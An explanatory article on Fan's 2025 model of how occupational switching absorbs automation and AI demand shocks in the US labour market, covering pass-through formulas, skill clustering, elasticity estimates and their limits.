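# Can the Labour Market Absorb Rapid AI Adoption by 2030?

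## What does it mean for a labour market to absorb a shock?

When a new machine or computer program reduces the demand for one occupation relative to others, some of its workers can move to other work, and those who stay may be paid less relative to everyone else. Absorption is the share of this fall in demand that workers offset by moving. The rest lowers the relative wages of those who stay, and economists call it the wage pass-through. If absorption is 70 per cent, pass-through is 30 per cent.

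In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) estimates that moves between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the shifts in US demand caused since the mid-1980s by automation, meaning industrial robots, machinery and non-AI software. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, the labour market would at first absorb less than one-third, because people change occupation slowly. Both figures describe pay in one occupation relative to another, and they exclude unemployment because everyone in the model has a job.

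### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Fan's model belongs to a family that treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews these models, using the smartphone as an example. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, checking quality, tracking stock, and advertising and selling the phone. Firms give each task to the workers or machines that do it most cheaply, so assembly may go to craft workers, to unskilled workers alongside computerised equipment, or to robots.

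When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker at some task, the firm automates the task and, at the old wage, wants fewer people in the occupation that used to do it. Acemoglu and two colleagues call this the displacement effect. A productivity effect works against it, because cheaper production raises output and with it demand for the remaining human tasks. Displacement affects only the people who did the automated tasks, while the productivity effect reaches everyone, so relative wages change unless automation affects all workers equally. The three economists sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. Wages in a group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 fell by about 12 per cent relative to other groups.

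Fan summarises all this in one number for each occupation, the share of the economy's tasks that its workers still perform. Automation lowers the number, and a technology that increases demand for an occupation raises it. Using US data from 1984 to 2015, Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, found that cheaper equipment raised demand for managers, professionals and mechanics, and lowered it for machine operators and for sales and administrative staff.

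An occupational demand shock is a change in how much labour employers want in one occupation relative to others. Its size is the change in relative wages it would cause if no workers changed occupation. For example, a negative shock of 30 per cent would, without such moves, lower the occupation's pay by 30 per cent relative to pay elsewhere.

An occupation's exposure to a technology is the share of its tasks that the technology could perform, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Fan measured exposure by giving ChatGPT 19,200 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and asking whether robots, machinery and software without AI could do each task unaided, and whether generative AI could. ChatGPT judged that AI could do about 6,000 of the tasks, roughly a third. It rated economists 86 per cent exposed to AI and 31 per cent exposed to automation without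 AI, and textile machine operators 2 per cent and 51 per cent. These ratings are a language model's guesses about feasibility, although Fan cites later studies in which such ratings correlated strongly with actual use of generative AI. Even a highly exposed occupation suffers no demand shock from the technology until firms adopt it.

### How moving spreads the loss

Suppose 100 clerks and 100 carers all earn the same pay, and software takes over part of the clerks' work. If nobody changed occupation, the clerks would compete for fewer tasks and their pay would fall by, say, 30 per cent relative to the carers'. But lower pay leads some clerks to move into care work. This makes clerks scarcer, which supports their wage, and carers more plentiful, which holds theirs down. The pay gap narrows, and carers bear part of the clerks' loss even though the software took over none of their tasks.

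How far the gap narrows depends on two quantities. The demand elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how strongly employers shift between occupations when relative wages change. With σ = 1.34, a 1 per cent fall in clerks' pay relative to carers' makes employers want 1.34 per cent more clerks relative to carers. The supply elasticity, θ (theta), measures how strongly workers shift. With θ = 3.12, the same fall cuts the supply of clerks relative to carers by 3.12 per cent.

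In Fan's model, each worker suits some occupations better than others and picks the one where the wage multiplied by suitability is highest. The more workers differ in what suits them, the fewer switch in response to a small wage gap, and the lower θ is.

Two relations are enough to derive the pass-through. On the employers' side, clerks' relative pay falls by the size of the shock, less whatever the departures win back. Each 1 per cent drop in the relative number of clerks raises their relative wage by 1/σ per cent, so:

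relative wage fall = shock − (relative employment fall ÷ σ)

On the workers' side, the wage gap determines how many leave:

relative employment fall = θ × relative wage fall

Substituting for employment and solving gives:

relative wage fall = shock × σ/(σ + θ)

Wage pass-through is therefore σ/(σ + θ), and absorption is θ/(σ + θ). With the values above, pass-through is 1.34/(1.34 + 3.12), or 0.30, and a shock worth 30 per cent of wages lowers the clerks' relative wage by 9 per cent. Their relative employment falls by 3.12 times as much, 28 per cent, which means that about 14 of the 100 clerks become carers. Dividing 28 by 1.34 gives 21, the points of relative wage loss that moving has averted. (Strictly, all these are changes in logarithms. On that scale a fall of 30 corresponds to an ordinary fall of 26 per cent, and a fall of 9 to one of 8.6.)

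If nobody can move, θ is zero and the whole shock falls on wages. If everybody would switch for a tiny pay gain, θ is very large and relative wages barely change. A high σ has two opposing effects. It raises pass-through, because employers who can easily make do with fewer clerks will not pay much more for those who remain. It also makes the shock smaller, because employers need only a small wage cut before they find other uses for the clerks. On balance, a 1 per cent loss of tasks lowers the relative wage by 1/(σ + θ) per cent, about 0.22 per cent here, so more flexibility among either employers or workers reduces the fall in wages.

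Fan took the value of σ from Caunedo and colleagues. Nobody records an occupation's output or its price, so they estimated σ by inferring both from the equipment each occupation uses and what that equipment costs. Their own estimate of θ, the supply elasticity, comes from a different model and is 0.3. It is not strictly comparable with 3.12, but using it in the formula would raise the pass-through from 30 to 82 per cent. The formula also assumes that a clerk finds every other occupation equally easy to enter. The estimate of 3.12 depends on that assumption, which Fan's full model drops.

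Acemoglu and colleagues follow groups of workers instead of occupations and find that losses spread in a related way. A group that loses tasks to machines can compete for tasks that other groups were doing. They estimate that a group bears about 45 per cent of a shock to the demand for its own labour and shifts the rest to others. Americans who had not finished high school lost 8.1 per cent of their real wages to automation between 1980 and 2016, and would have lost 16.2 per cent if they had not been able to compete for other groups' tasks.

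### Relative and absolute wages

The formula gives clerks' pay only relative to carers' pay, so clerks could end up richer or poorer than before. Suppose that carers' real pay rises by 15 per cent over the same years because the software makes the whole economy more productive. A relative loss of 9 per cent then leaves clerks about 5 per cent better off. If carers' real pay stands still, clerks are 9 per cent worse off, even though absorption is the same in both cases.

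In Fan's equations, growth in total output is a separate term that raises all wages by the same proportion. It cancels out of any comparison between occupations, and Fan leaves it aside. A given percentage fall in wages in exposed occupations is therefore always a fall relative to other occupations.

Estimating the change in absolute wages also requires an estimate of the productivity gain. Acemoglu and colleagues use a model in which average wages must rise in proportion to productivity, provided that markets are competitive, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost. The productivity gain depends on how much money the machines save. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces displaces as many people as a much cheaper one but adds little to output. They assume a saving of 30 per cent in every sector, based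 on studies of industrial robots in manufacturing. On that assumption, automation raised average US wages by 4.4 per cent between 1980 and 2016. College graduates gained 17.6 per cent, while high-school graduates lost 4.3 per cent in real terms. A smaller saving would mean a smaller average gain and deeper losses for high-school graduates.

### The two counterfactual questions

Fan uses a model to consider two counterfactuals, or what would happen if one thing were different. Fan first considers what American wages would have looked like if firms had never adopted the automation that spread from the mid-1980s, and then how much of the shock the labour market would absorb if AI reached the scale of that automation by 2030, in a few years instead of a few decades.

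Official figures record US pay and employment after firms have automated and workers have moved, so they do not show what wages would have been without automation. In the example, a statistician would see that clerks' relative pay had fallen by 9 per cent and their relative numbers by 28 per cent, and would need a value of σ to infer the size of the shock. With σ = 1.34, the shock is 9 + 28/1.34, or 30 per cent, and the labour market absorbed 70 per cent of it. With σ = 2, the same figures would imply a shock of only 23 per cent and absorption of 61 per cent.

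In real occupations, pay and employment can move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers therefore look good for accounting clerks if judged by pay alone, but bad if judged by employment.

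Autor and Thompson argue that software took the simpler tasks from accounting clerks and left them with problem-solving that fewer people can do. From inventory clerks it took the demanding tasks and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. In both cases the technology changed who was qualified for the job, so it acted like a shift in the supply of workers. They acknowledge that, for accounting clerks, customers may instead have wanted little more bookkeeping once it became cheaper. Fan's model does not let automation change who is qualified and treats it purely as a change in demand for workers. The defence is that, across occupations, pay and employment both fell where exposure to automation was greatest, as they would after a fall in demand.

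Average pay also misleads because the people in an occupation change. Fan used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that interviews the same Americans over many years, to compare occupations fully exposed to automation with unexposed ones. Measured by occupational averages, the relative wage of the exposed occupations had fallen by 30 log points, or about 26 per cent, by 2019. Among people followed within the same occupation, it had fallen by 60 log points, or about 45 per cent. Workers who were especially good at an exposed occupation tended to stay in it while others left, which raised the average.

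The effects of AI by 2030 cannot be observed yet, so Fan assumes a shock in which each point of exposure to AI reduces demand for an occupation by as much as a point of exposure to automation did. Fan also assumes the pace of adoption, because firms in the model do not decide when to adopt. The model estimates how the labour market would respond to a shock of a chosen size and speed, but not how likely that shock is.

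## Why does it matter whether the affected occupations are alike?

The clerks in the earlier example could move into care work, which the software did not affect. Suppose the same software also takes over tasks in bookkeeping, payroll and customer records. A clerk could learn any of these jobs quickly, but pay is falling in all of them. Care work pays the same as before, but it requires abilities that many clerks lack. Fewer clerks therefore move to better-paid work, and clerks' wages fall further.

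Fan uses the term "clustering" for when a technology's effects concentrate in occupations that use similar skills. A data analyst can most easily move into financial analysis or market research, and both are about as exposed to AI as data analysis. An assembly worker can most easily turn to welding or construction, where machines have also taken over tasks.

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How General Is Human Capital?*, used detailed data on the tasks in each occupation and found that workers tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and more so as they gain experience. They also found that skills are more portable than economists had thought, so differences between occupations hinder movement but don't prevent it.

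### How workers choose an occupation in Fan's model

Each worker draws a random productivity for every occupation, a number that measures how well the worker suits it. Workers multiply this number by the wage when they choose an occupation.

Suppose a worker scores 1.2 for data analysis, 1.1 for market research and 0.7 for welding, and all three jobs pay $100 a day. The worker compares 120, 110 and 70 and becomes a data analyst. If data analysts' pay falls by 10 per cent, the figures become 108, 110 and 70, and the worker moves to market research. If pay falls by 10 per cent in both occupations, they become 108, 99 and 70, so the worker stays in data analysis and bears the whole cut. Pay in both occupations would have to fall by about 42 per cent before this worker took up welding.

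The scores in this example reflect Fan's assumption that productivity draws are correlated across similar occupations. Somebody who is well suited to data analysis is probably well suited to market research too, but their data analysis score is little help in predicting how well they would suit welding. A parameter called ρ (rho) sets the strength of the correlation, from zero, where the draws are independent, to just under one, where a worker suits two similar occupations almost equally. When ρ is high, a worker's two scores are usually close, so a small difference in pay is enough to make the worker switch.

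Fan compares occupations by how much each relies on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. The shares are 79, 7 and 14 per cent for economists, 73, 19 and 8 per cent for electrical engineers, and 52, 47 and 1 per cent for textile machine operators. Skill distance is the difference between two such sets of shares, so economists and electrical engineers are closer to each other than either is to textile machine operators.

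For each of these skills, a worker draws one score per occupation, and the scores are correlated across occupations. Fan then weights each score by how productive the skill is in that occupation, and the worker's productivity there comes from whichever skill gives the best result. Two occupations are therefore close substitutes for workers if they rely on the same skill and that skill transfers easily between them. Each skill has its own correlation parameter, ρ, because general problem-solving may transfer more easily than the ability to run a particular machine.

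Fan's three skills are a compact way to describe which occupations tend to suit the same people, not a claim that people have exactly three skills. With 300 occupations, a separate elasticity for every pair would require 90,000 numbers. Fan's version needs four parameters (θ and three values of ρ), plus skill shares taken from occupational data.

In the baseline model, a well-suited worker does the job with less effort but produces no more than anyone else. Fan also solves a version in which suitability raises output. In that version, a wage rise draws in workers who are less productive at the job, so the effective supply of labour responds less and wages change more after a shock. The labour market therefore absorbs shocks more easily in the baseline.

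### What the standard model leaves out

If every ρ is zero, Fan's model reduces to the standard constant elasticity of substitution model, in which a single number, θ, describes all movement between occupations. When data analysts' pay rises, market research and welding then lose the same percentage of their workers, however similar either occupation is to data analysis. The ratio of market researchers to welders depends only on what those two occupations pay.

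Economists still use this assumption because it keeps a model simple. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) studies how technologies such as AI affect occupational wages, using one reallocation elasticity for workers and two elasticities for the demand side. Such a model can show how workers' overall willingness to move affects wages, but not whether a shock to ten similar occupations does more damage than an equal shock to ten unrelated ones.

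A compromise is to sort occupations into groups, where workers move easily within a group but less easily between groups. Fan's full model has no fixed borders between groups, because each occupation can rely on several skills in different proportions. The grouped version is easier to follow, and Fan uses it for an example with four occupations.

### Four occupations

Suppose the economy has four occupations of equal size, two cognitive (data analysts and market researchers) and two manual (welders and assemblers). Let σ, the demand elasticity, be 1.34 as before. The elasticity between groups, θ, is now 1.10, and ρ within each group is 0.77. Fan estimated θ and ρ from American employment data, and the estimate of ρ for cognitive skills is used here for both groups. This θ is much lower than the 3.12 used for the clerks because it leaves out the extra movement between similar occupations,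 which ρ now captures.

If data analysts' pay rises by 1 per cent and other wages stay the same, employment changes as follows.

| Occupation | Change in employment with ρ = 0.77 and θ = 1.10 | Change in the standard model with θ = 3.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysts | +2.67% | +2.34% |
| Market researchers | −2.12% | −0.78% |
| Welders | −0.28% | −0.78% |
| Assemblers | −0.28% | −0.78% |

The total response is similar in the two models, but the new data analysts come from different places. In Fan's version, about four in five were market researchers, while in the standard model a third came from each of the other occupations.

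The figure for market researchers is the sum of two losses. Every occupation loses workers in proportion to the size of the occupation whose pay has risen, which gives 1.10 × 0.25, or 0.28. Market researchers lose a further θ × ρ/(1 − ρ) × 0.5, or 1.84, because they rely on the same skill as data analysts. The factor of 0.5 measures how far the two occupations overlap in the workforce that uses that skill. In the full model, Fan sums such terms over all three skills.

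Fan arranges these responses in a matrix, Θ (capital theta), with a row for each occupation whose employment changes and a column for each occupation whose wage changes. This matrix replaces the single θ in the clerks' example. Each row adds up to zero because nobody has a reason to move if all wages rise by the same percentage.

### The pass-through matrix

The two relations behind the clerks' example still hold, but each now covers all the occupations at once. On the employers' side:

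wage changes = shocks − (employment changes ÷ σ)

On the workers' side:

employment changes = Θ × wage changes

Substituting the second into the first gives (I + Θ/σ) × wage changes = shocks, and therefore:

wage changes = (I + Θ/σ)⁻¹ × shocks

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and is the matrix equivalent of the number one. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing. With a single elasticity, the expression becomes 1/(1 + θ/σ), or σ/(σ + θ). As before, the calculation leaves out growth in total output and treats percentages as changes in logarithms.

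Suppose that AI takes over tasks from data analysts alone, and that the shock is equal to 30 per cent of their wages. The matrix gives a wage fall of 14.9 per cent for data analysts, 8.3 per cent for market researchers and 3.4 per cent each for welders and assemblers. These falls add up to 30, so in this example moving between occupations spreads the loss without reducing its total. Market researchers have the second-largest loss, although AI does none of their work, because most people who leave data analysis become market researchers. Relative to welders, data analysts lose 11.5 per cent and market researchers 5 per cent.

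Because workers can move more easily between some occupations than others, an occupation's wages depend on what happens to its neighbours as well as on its own exposure. *The impact of labour demand shocks when occupational labour supplies are heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2024) also stresses that effects between occupations shape how the labour market responds to shocks, but it uses a different model. It gives each pair of occupations its own moving cost and uses how often German workers switch between the two to infer the elasticities. This approach can capture barriers that Fan's measure of skill distance would miss, such as a licence requirement that separates two occupations with identical skills.

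### Splitting a shock into patterns

With hundreds of occupations, the pass-through matrix is too large to inspect entry by entry. Fan therefore splits every shock into simpler patterns. Each is a set of wage changes to which workers respond with employment changes of the same shape, multiplied by a number λ (lambda). If wages fall by 1 per cent in both cognitive occupations and rise by 1 per cent in both manual ones, for example, employment falls by 1.10 per cent in the first pair and rises by 1.10 per cent in the second, so λ is 1.10. (In matrix algebra, the patterns are the eigenvectors of Θ, and the λs are its eigenvalues.)

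Any shock to the four occupations is a sum of four patterns. Within each pattern, the formula from the clerks' example applies with λ in place of θ, so pass-through is σ/(σ + λ).

| Pattern | λ | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| All four occupations lose equally | 0 | 100% |
| Both cognitive occupations lose and both manual ones gain | θ = 1.10 | 55% |
| Data analysts lose and market researchers gain | θ/(1 − ρ) = 4.78 | 22% |
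| Welders lose and assemblers gain | θ/(1 − ρ) = 4.78 | 22% |

The uniform pattern passes through completely because nobody can gain by moving, but it leaves relative wages unchanged.

The 30 per cent shock to data analysts is the sum of three of these patterns. The first is a 7.5 per cent cut to every occupation. The second is a 7.5 per cent cut to each cognitive occupation and an equal gain for each manual one. The third is a 15 per cent cut to data analysts and an equal gain for market researchers. Multiplying each part by its pass-through gives data analysts a loss of 7.5 + 4.1 + 3.3 = 14.9 per cent, the same as before.

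Clustering matters when the technology affects two occupations instead of one. Suppose first that it reduces demand for data analysts and welders by 30 per cent each and does not change demand for market researchers or assemblers. Every displaced worker then has a similar, unaffected occupation to move to. Data analysts' wages fall by 6.6 per cent relative to market researchers' wages, and welders' wages fall by the same amount relative to assemblers' wages. About 16 per cent of workers leave each affected occupation.

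Now suppose the technology reduces demand for data analysts and market researchers by 30 per cent each. The shock is as large as before and affects as many people, but the only unaffected occupations are manual. About 9 of every 100 workers leave the affected occupations, and the wages of those who stay fall by 16.5 per cent relative to manual wages, two and a half times as much as in the first case. Absorption drops from 78 to 45 per cent.

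The standard model with θ = 3.12 gives a relative fall of 9 per cent in both cases, which overstates the loss when the affected occupations have little in common and understates it when they are alike. A single average elasticity is therefore a reasonable guide only for shocks that mix the two kinds of movement in about the same proportion as the data used to estimate it.

How much easier it is to adjust to a dispersed shock depends on ρ. If ρ were 0.48, Fan's estimate for manual skills, λ within a pair would be 2.1 instead of 4.78, and pass-through would be 39 per cent instead of 22. Pass-through for a whole group would stay at 55 per cent, because in this example ρ has no effect on movement between groups.

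The example of four occupations in two groups that workers cannot move between exaggerates the contrast. Most real occupations mix several skills, which gives workers some route out of an affected group. Among the 306 occupations in Fan's data, the smallest λ above zero is about 1.8, which means a pass-through of 43 per cent. Exposure to both automation and AI falls disproportionately on patterns with λ near this lower end.

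### Where the idea comes from

The idea that similar workers compete most directly predates Fan's model and comes from assignment theory, which studies how markets match different workers to different jobs. *The Wage Distribution in a Model of the Assignment of Skills* (Teulings, 1995) places workers on a scale of skill and jobs on a scale of complexity. In the model, highly skilled workers are better at every job, but their advantage is greatest in complex ones, so the market assigns the most skilled people to the most complex work. Estimates for the Netherlands supported the model.

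Teulings (2002), in *Comparative Advantage, Relative Wages, and the Accumulation of Human Capital*, worked out what such a model implies when the supply of one type of worker grows. Employers choose directly only between workers at neighbouring skill levels. The new workers take some tasks from the people just above and just below them, who in turn take tasks from their own neighbours, and so on along the skill scale. Wages fall most at the new workers' skill level, and the effect fades with distance from it. Teulings called this property a distance-dependent elasticity of substitution, or DIDES, a name Fan adopts. In the standard model, by contrast, a larger supply of one type lowers that type's wage and raises all other wages by the same amount.

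Teulings points to the United States in the 1980s as evidence. The real minimum wage fell, which made it profitable to hire people who had previously been too expensive. Relative wages dropped sharply at the bottom of the wage distribution, and the effect gradually faded further up.

Teulings's model ranks workers on a single scale of skill, and pay rises steadily with skill, so a worker's wage is enough to identify the worker's type. This is awkward for questions about occupations, because a welder and a bookkeeper with the same pay are then interchangeable. Fan uses three kinds of skill instead, which puts these two workers far apart even if they earn the same.

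Fan credits distance dependence to assignment theory and presents the new contribution as the first measurement of it with data on occupations. The correlated draws give explicit formulas for employment in each occupation, and Fan estimates their parameters from changes in employment and average wages, without observing individual workers' abilities. Fan also adds an application to technology, comparing the pattern of a shock with the pattern of workers' mobility.

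Teulings also warns that elasticities of substitution depend heavily on how finely researchers divide workers into types, because neighbouring types become closer substitutes as the categories narrow. Fan's values are for 306 occupations and may not hold for a list of 20 or 1,000.

Fan's model is also limited because it keeps skill distances fixed while technology changes the demand for labour. Autor and Thompson's example of inventory clerks suggests that the distances can change too, because computers opened that occupation to many more people and so, in Fan's terms, brought it closer to others. If AI does the same to some cognitive occupations, workers elsewhere would find them easier to enter. Incumbents would then face more competition, and a model with fixed distances would understate the fall in their wages.

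## How easily do workers change occupation, and how much of a shock reaches wages?

Fan estimated the values of θ and ρ in the four-occupation example from how Americans responded when automation began to lower pay in some occupations relative to others. This required data on how similar any two occupations are, how exposed each one was to automation, and how its pay and employment then changed. The estimates cover two to three decades, long enough for people to retrain and for young workers to choose other careers.

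### Measuring skills and exposure

O*NET rates each occupation on hundreds of items, such as how much mathematics the work involves. Fan kept 218 of these and condensed them into three scores with principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping measures with a few. To give each score a clear meaning, mathematics counts only towards the cognitive score, mechanical knowledge only towards the manual score, and social perceptiveness only towards the interpersonal score. The three scores capture 58 per cent of the variation in the items, so the model leaves out about two-fifths of the measured differences between occupations.

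Fan converts the scores into skill shares by weighting each score by how much of the variation it explains, which favours cognitive skills. Textile machine operators, for example, score about twice as high on manual skills as on cognitive skills, but their cognitive share is slightly larger than their manual share. The ratings are also recent, so the model describes 1980 jobs by what the same occupations involve today.

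ChatGPT's exposure ratings classed generative AI, but not older machinery, as able to explain the economic effects of policies to the public. They classed older machinery, but not AI, as able to take finished items off a textile machine, and both as able to record the quantity of material processed. The AI ratings have a correlation of 0.83 with an earlier measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which is only partly reassuring because that measure also relied on a language model, alongside human raters. The ratings for older machinery broadly agree with earlier measures based on how routine an occupation is and on automation patents.

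Some individual ratings are hard to believe. Licensed practical nurses are rated 47 per cent exposed to automation without AI, almost as much as textile machine operators, at 51 per cent.

### How exposed workers responded

Fan tracked pay in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics from 1976 to 2019, following people for as long as they stayed in the same occupation. Pay in more and less exposed occupations moved in parallel until 1985, then diverged for both men and women until the gap reached the 60 log points mentioned earlier. Census data for 1980 and 2000, and a similar official survey for 2010, show that a fully exposed occupation's share of employment also fell, by 100 log points (63 per cent) relative to an unexposed one.

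In the standard model, the supply elasticity is roughly the employment response divided by the pay response. If an occupation's relative pay falls by 10 per cent and its relative employment by 31 per cent, θ is about 3.1. Separating θ from ρ also requires knowing which occupations gained workers. Growth in cognitive work at the expense of exposed manual work is evidence about θ, and shifts between occupations that use the same skill but differ in exposure are evidence about ρ.

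Fan therefore split workers into eight groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, and assumed that automation changed an occupation's wage equally for every group. Because the groups started out in different jobs, the same wage changes should have led them to move between occupations differently. Men worked disproportionately in manual occupations and provide most of the evidence on moves between skills. Women's jobs were more varied, which helps to estimate how readily workers move between similar occupations. Fan then chose the values of θ and ρ that best reproduce how each group's distribution across the 306 occupations changed.

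### The estimates and their margins of error

The table gives the main results, with standard errors in brackets. The data are compatible with any value within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| | Standard model, 1980–2000 | Fan's model, 1980–2000 | Fan's model, 1980–2010 | Fan's model, white women only, 1980–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 3.12 (0.20) | 1.10 (0.23) | 1.02 (0.50) | 2.29 (2.08) |
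| ρ, cognitive skills | 0 by assumption | 0.77 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.17) | 0.65 (0.36) |
| ρ, interpersonal skills | 0 by assumption | 0.75 (0.13) | 0.72 (0.19) | 0.62 (0.41) |
| ρ, manual skills | 0 by assumption | 0.48 (0.18) | 0.44 (0.23) | 0.39 (0.44) |

When the model accounts for similarity between occupations, θ falls from 3.12 to 1.10. About two-thirds of the movement that the standard model attributes to general flexibility was therefore between occupations that use the same skill. The elasticity between such occupations, θ/(1 − ρ), is 4.8 for cognitive skills, 4.4 for interpersonal skills and 2.1 for manual skills. Fan uses the 1980–2000 values in all the long-run results.

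The data clearly reject the standard model's assumption that every ρ is zero, since the estimate of 0.77 is about six standard errors from zero. The gap between the cognitive and manual values of ρ is 0.29, only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two errors are independent. This is weak evidence that manual skills transfer less easily than cognitive ones, yet Fan relies on that difference to explain why automation and AI have different effects.

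A high ρ also makes the elasticity very sensitive to errors in ρ. One standard error in either direction puts the cognitive ρ between 0.64 and 0.90, which gives an elasticity between cognitive occupations of 3.1 to 11. This estimate matters most for AI, but it comes from the response to a technology that mainly affected manual work. Uncertainty about θ also affects how much of a shock reaches wages. In the four-occupation example, 55 per cent of a shock to a whole skill group did so, but the figure would be 46 or 68 per cent with θ two standard errors higher or lower.

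The results for white women alone are too imprecise to learn much from. Fan suggests that their θ is high partly because many women entered the workforce in these years, and newcomers choose occupations more freely than people who already have one.

Fan also tried a simpler approach, sorting occupations into fixed groups, first by broad sector and then by main skill. The elasticity between groups was 2.67 and 2.05, compared with 1.10 in the full model, and four of the six correlations within groups were indistinguishable from zero. Fan concludes that occupations mix too many skills to fit into separate groups. A sceptic could reply that strong clustering appears only with one measure of skill distance, and the low value of θ does depend on that measure being right.

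### Did people leave only because of pay?

The estimates treat departures from exposed occupations as responses to falling pay. If people also left for other reasons, the true θ is lower and pass-through is higher. Fan therefore has to assume that exposure to automation is unrelated to such shifts in labour supply. The argument is that exposure depends on whether programmable rules can describe a task, not on workers' preferences or skills. Pay in exposed occupations also followed the same trend as in other occupations before 1985, and afterwards pay and employment fell together, as they would after a fall in demand.

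That rules out a change in supply alone, but supply and demand may both have changed. For example, young people who stay in education longer might avoid factory work whatever it pays. Employment in exposed occupations would then shrink by more than the wage cut alone would cause.

Education could also bias the estimates in the other direction. The measured wage effect shrinks by about a quarter when Fan allows the financial return to education to change over time. Fan leaves this adjustment out of the main results, reasoning that new workers choose their schooling partly in response to such changes. With it, the same departures would follow from a smaller wage cut, so workers would look more mobile. In the standard model, θ would rise from 3.12 to roughly 4.2, and pass-through would fall from 30 to about 24 per cent.

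Inventors may also respond to the labour market for particular workers. If firms developed welding robots because welders were already becoming scarce, some welders left before the robots arrived. Liu et al. (2025), who measure exposure by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of tasks, warn of this problem and design a separate statistical strategy to deal with it. Fan's measure reduces the problem because it covers what is technically feasible, not what firms installed. But ChatGPT judged feasibility in hindsight, after inventors had already chosen which machines to build. The parallel trends in pay before 1985 are stronger evidence against the problem, since a growing shortage would probably have raised wages in the exposed occupations.

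### Technology compared with trade and ageing

Workers respond least when a shock affects occupations with high cognitive and low manual requirements differently from occupations with the reverse. A worker can then escape a loss only by switching to a very different kind of work. Fan finds that this pattern accounts for 23 per cent of the variation in exposure to automation and 44 per cent of the variation in exposure to AI.

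For comparison, Fan applies the same method to two other changes in demand. Imports from China between 1991 and 2014 reduced demand for manufacturing workers, including machine operators, engineers and managers, whose skills are quite different. The largest part of this shock, 34 per cent, falls on a pattern with λ of about 2.1. Population ageing shifted spending towards health care and away from goods for children. Much of the effect of ageing falls on patterns with λ above 2.5, where, for example, a childcare worker can move into care for the elderly.

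The contrast with trade is smaller than it sounds. With σ = 1.34, the least flexible pattern (λ of about 1.8) has a pass-through of 43 per cent, against 39 per cent at λ = 2.1 and 35 per cent at λ = 2.5. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because Fan splits up shifts in demand for trade and ageing, but for automation and AI splits up exposure, which stands in for the effect on wages. Converting exposure into shifts in demand would move some weight towards the more flexible patterns.

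The least flexible pattern accounts for 31 per cent of the variation in automation exposure for men but 10 per cent for women, because women were less concentrated in manual work. For AI exposure, the shares are 51 per cent for men and 34 per cent for women, although Fan writes that the difference disappears.

### Pass-through by occupation

For each occupation, Fan divides the relative wage change by the size of the shock, which is the wage change plus 1/σ times the employment change. For automation, the wage changes are estimates for 1980 to 2010, and the employment changes come from the model. For AI, Fan assumes that each point of exposure lowers relative wages by as much as a point of exposure to automation did, so the AI results do not measure AI's actual effects.

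Pass-through ranges from about 20 to 50 per cent across occupations for both technologies. It averages 35 per cent for automation and 37 per cent for AI, compared with 30 per cent in the standard model, so the labour market absorbs nearly two-thirds of the average shock in the long run. Pass-through is higher, at 40 to 45 per cent, for production and transport workers, whom automation affected most. A 30 per cent shock therefore lowers their relative pay by up to 13.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the standard model.

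For AI, pass-through is highest in the least exposed occupations, at 40 to 45 per cent, compared with around 35 per cent in the most exposed. Occupations that AI barely touches still experience a shock, because employers want more of their labour relative to that of exposed occupations. Their pass-through is the share of this relative gain that goes into higher relative pay instead of attracting more workers. Fan argues that it is higher because cognitive workers who lose out to AI cannot easily take up work that requires manual or interpersonal skills, so few newcomers arrive to hold wages down.

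Exposure to AI also varies widely among cognitive occupations. Chief executives are 28 per cent exposed and economists 86 per cent, although both rely mainly on cognitive skills. Some cognitive workers can therefore move to similar but less exposed work. Manual occupations mostly have low exposure and gain together, so only workers moving in from outside the group can compete the gain away.

In the four-occupation example, suppose AI reduces demand by 40 per cent for data analysts and 20 per cent for market researchers, and leaves demand for welders and assemblers unchanged. The average fall is 15 per cent, so relative to the average, demand falls by 25 percentage points for data analysts and rises by 15 points each for welders and assemblers. Welders' relative pay rises by 8 per cent, which is 55 per cent of their gain in demand. Data analysts' relative pay falls by 10 per cent, which is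 42 per cent of their loss. The share is smaller for data analysts because some of them move to market research.

Fan infers from the high pass-through that AI raises pay for those who benefit by more than it lowers pay for those it displaces. The pass-through ratios alone do not establish this, since welders in the example have the higher pass-through but the smaller change in pay. The gain is also only relative, so welders could be worse off than before if all wages fell.

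These figures have changed between versions of the paper. Fan's September 2025 draft gave a range of 25 to 45 per cent and a mean of 36 per cent for both automation and AI. The estimates of θ and ρ are identical in the September and December versions, so the latest revision came from later steps in the calculation. The small gap between automation and AI was absent in September, so it is weak evidence that their effects differ.

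### What the demand elasticity and workers' talent change

The σ value of 1.34 comes from Caunedo and colleagues, not from the data used to estimate θ and ρ. As in the clerks' example, a different value would change the size of the shock inferred from the same fall in wages. For automation, the mean pass-through of 35 per cent would become 29 per cent with σ = 1 and 45 per cent with σ = 2. Fan's underlying theory requires σ to be above 1, so 29 per cent is a lower limit.

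A single σ is also a strong simplification. Fan models in detail how workers move more easily between similar occupations, but employers in the model can replace a data analyst with a welder as easily as with a market researcher. If employers also substitute more easily between similar occupations, one σ cannot describe their response both to a shock concentrated in similar occupations and to one spread across dissimilar occupations.

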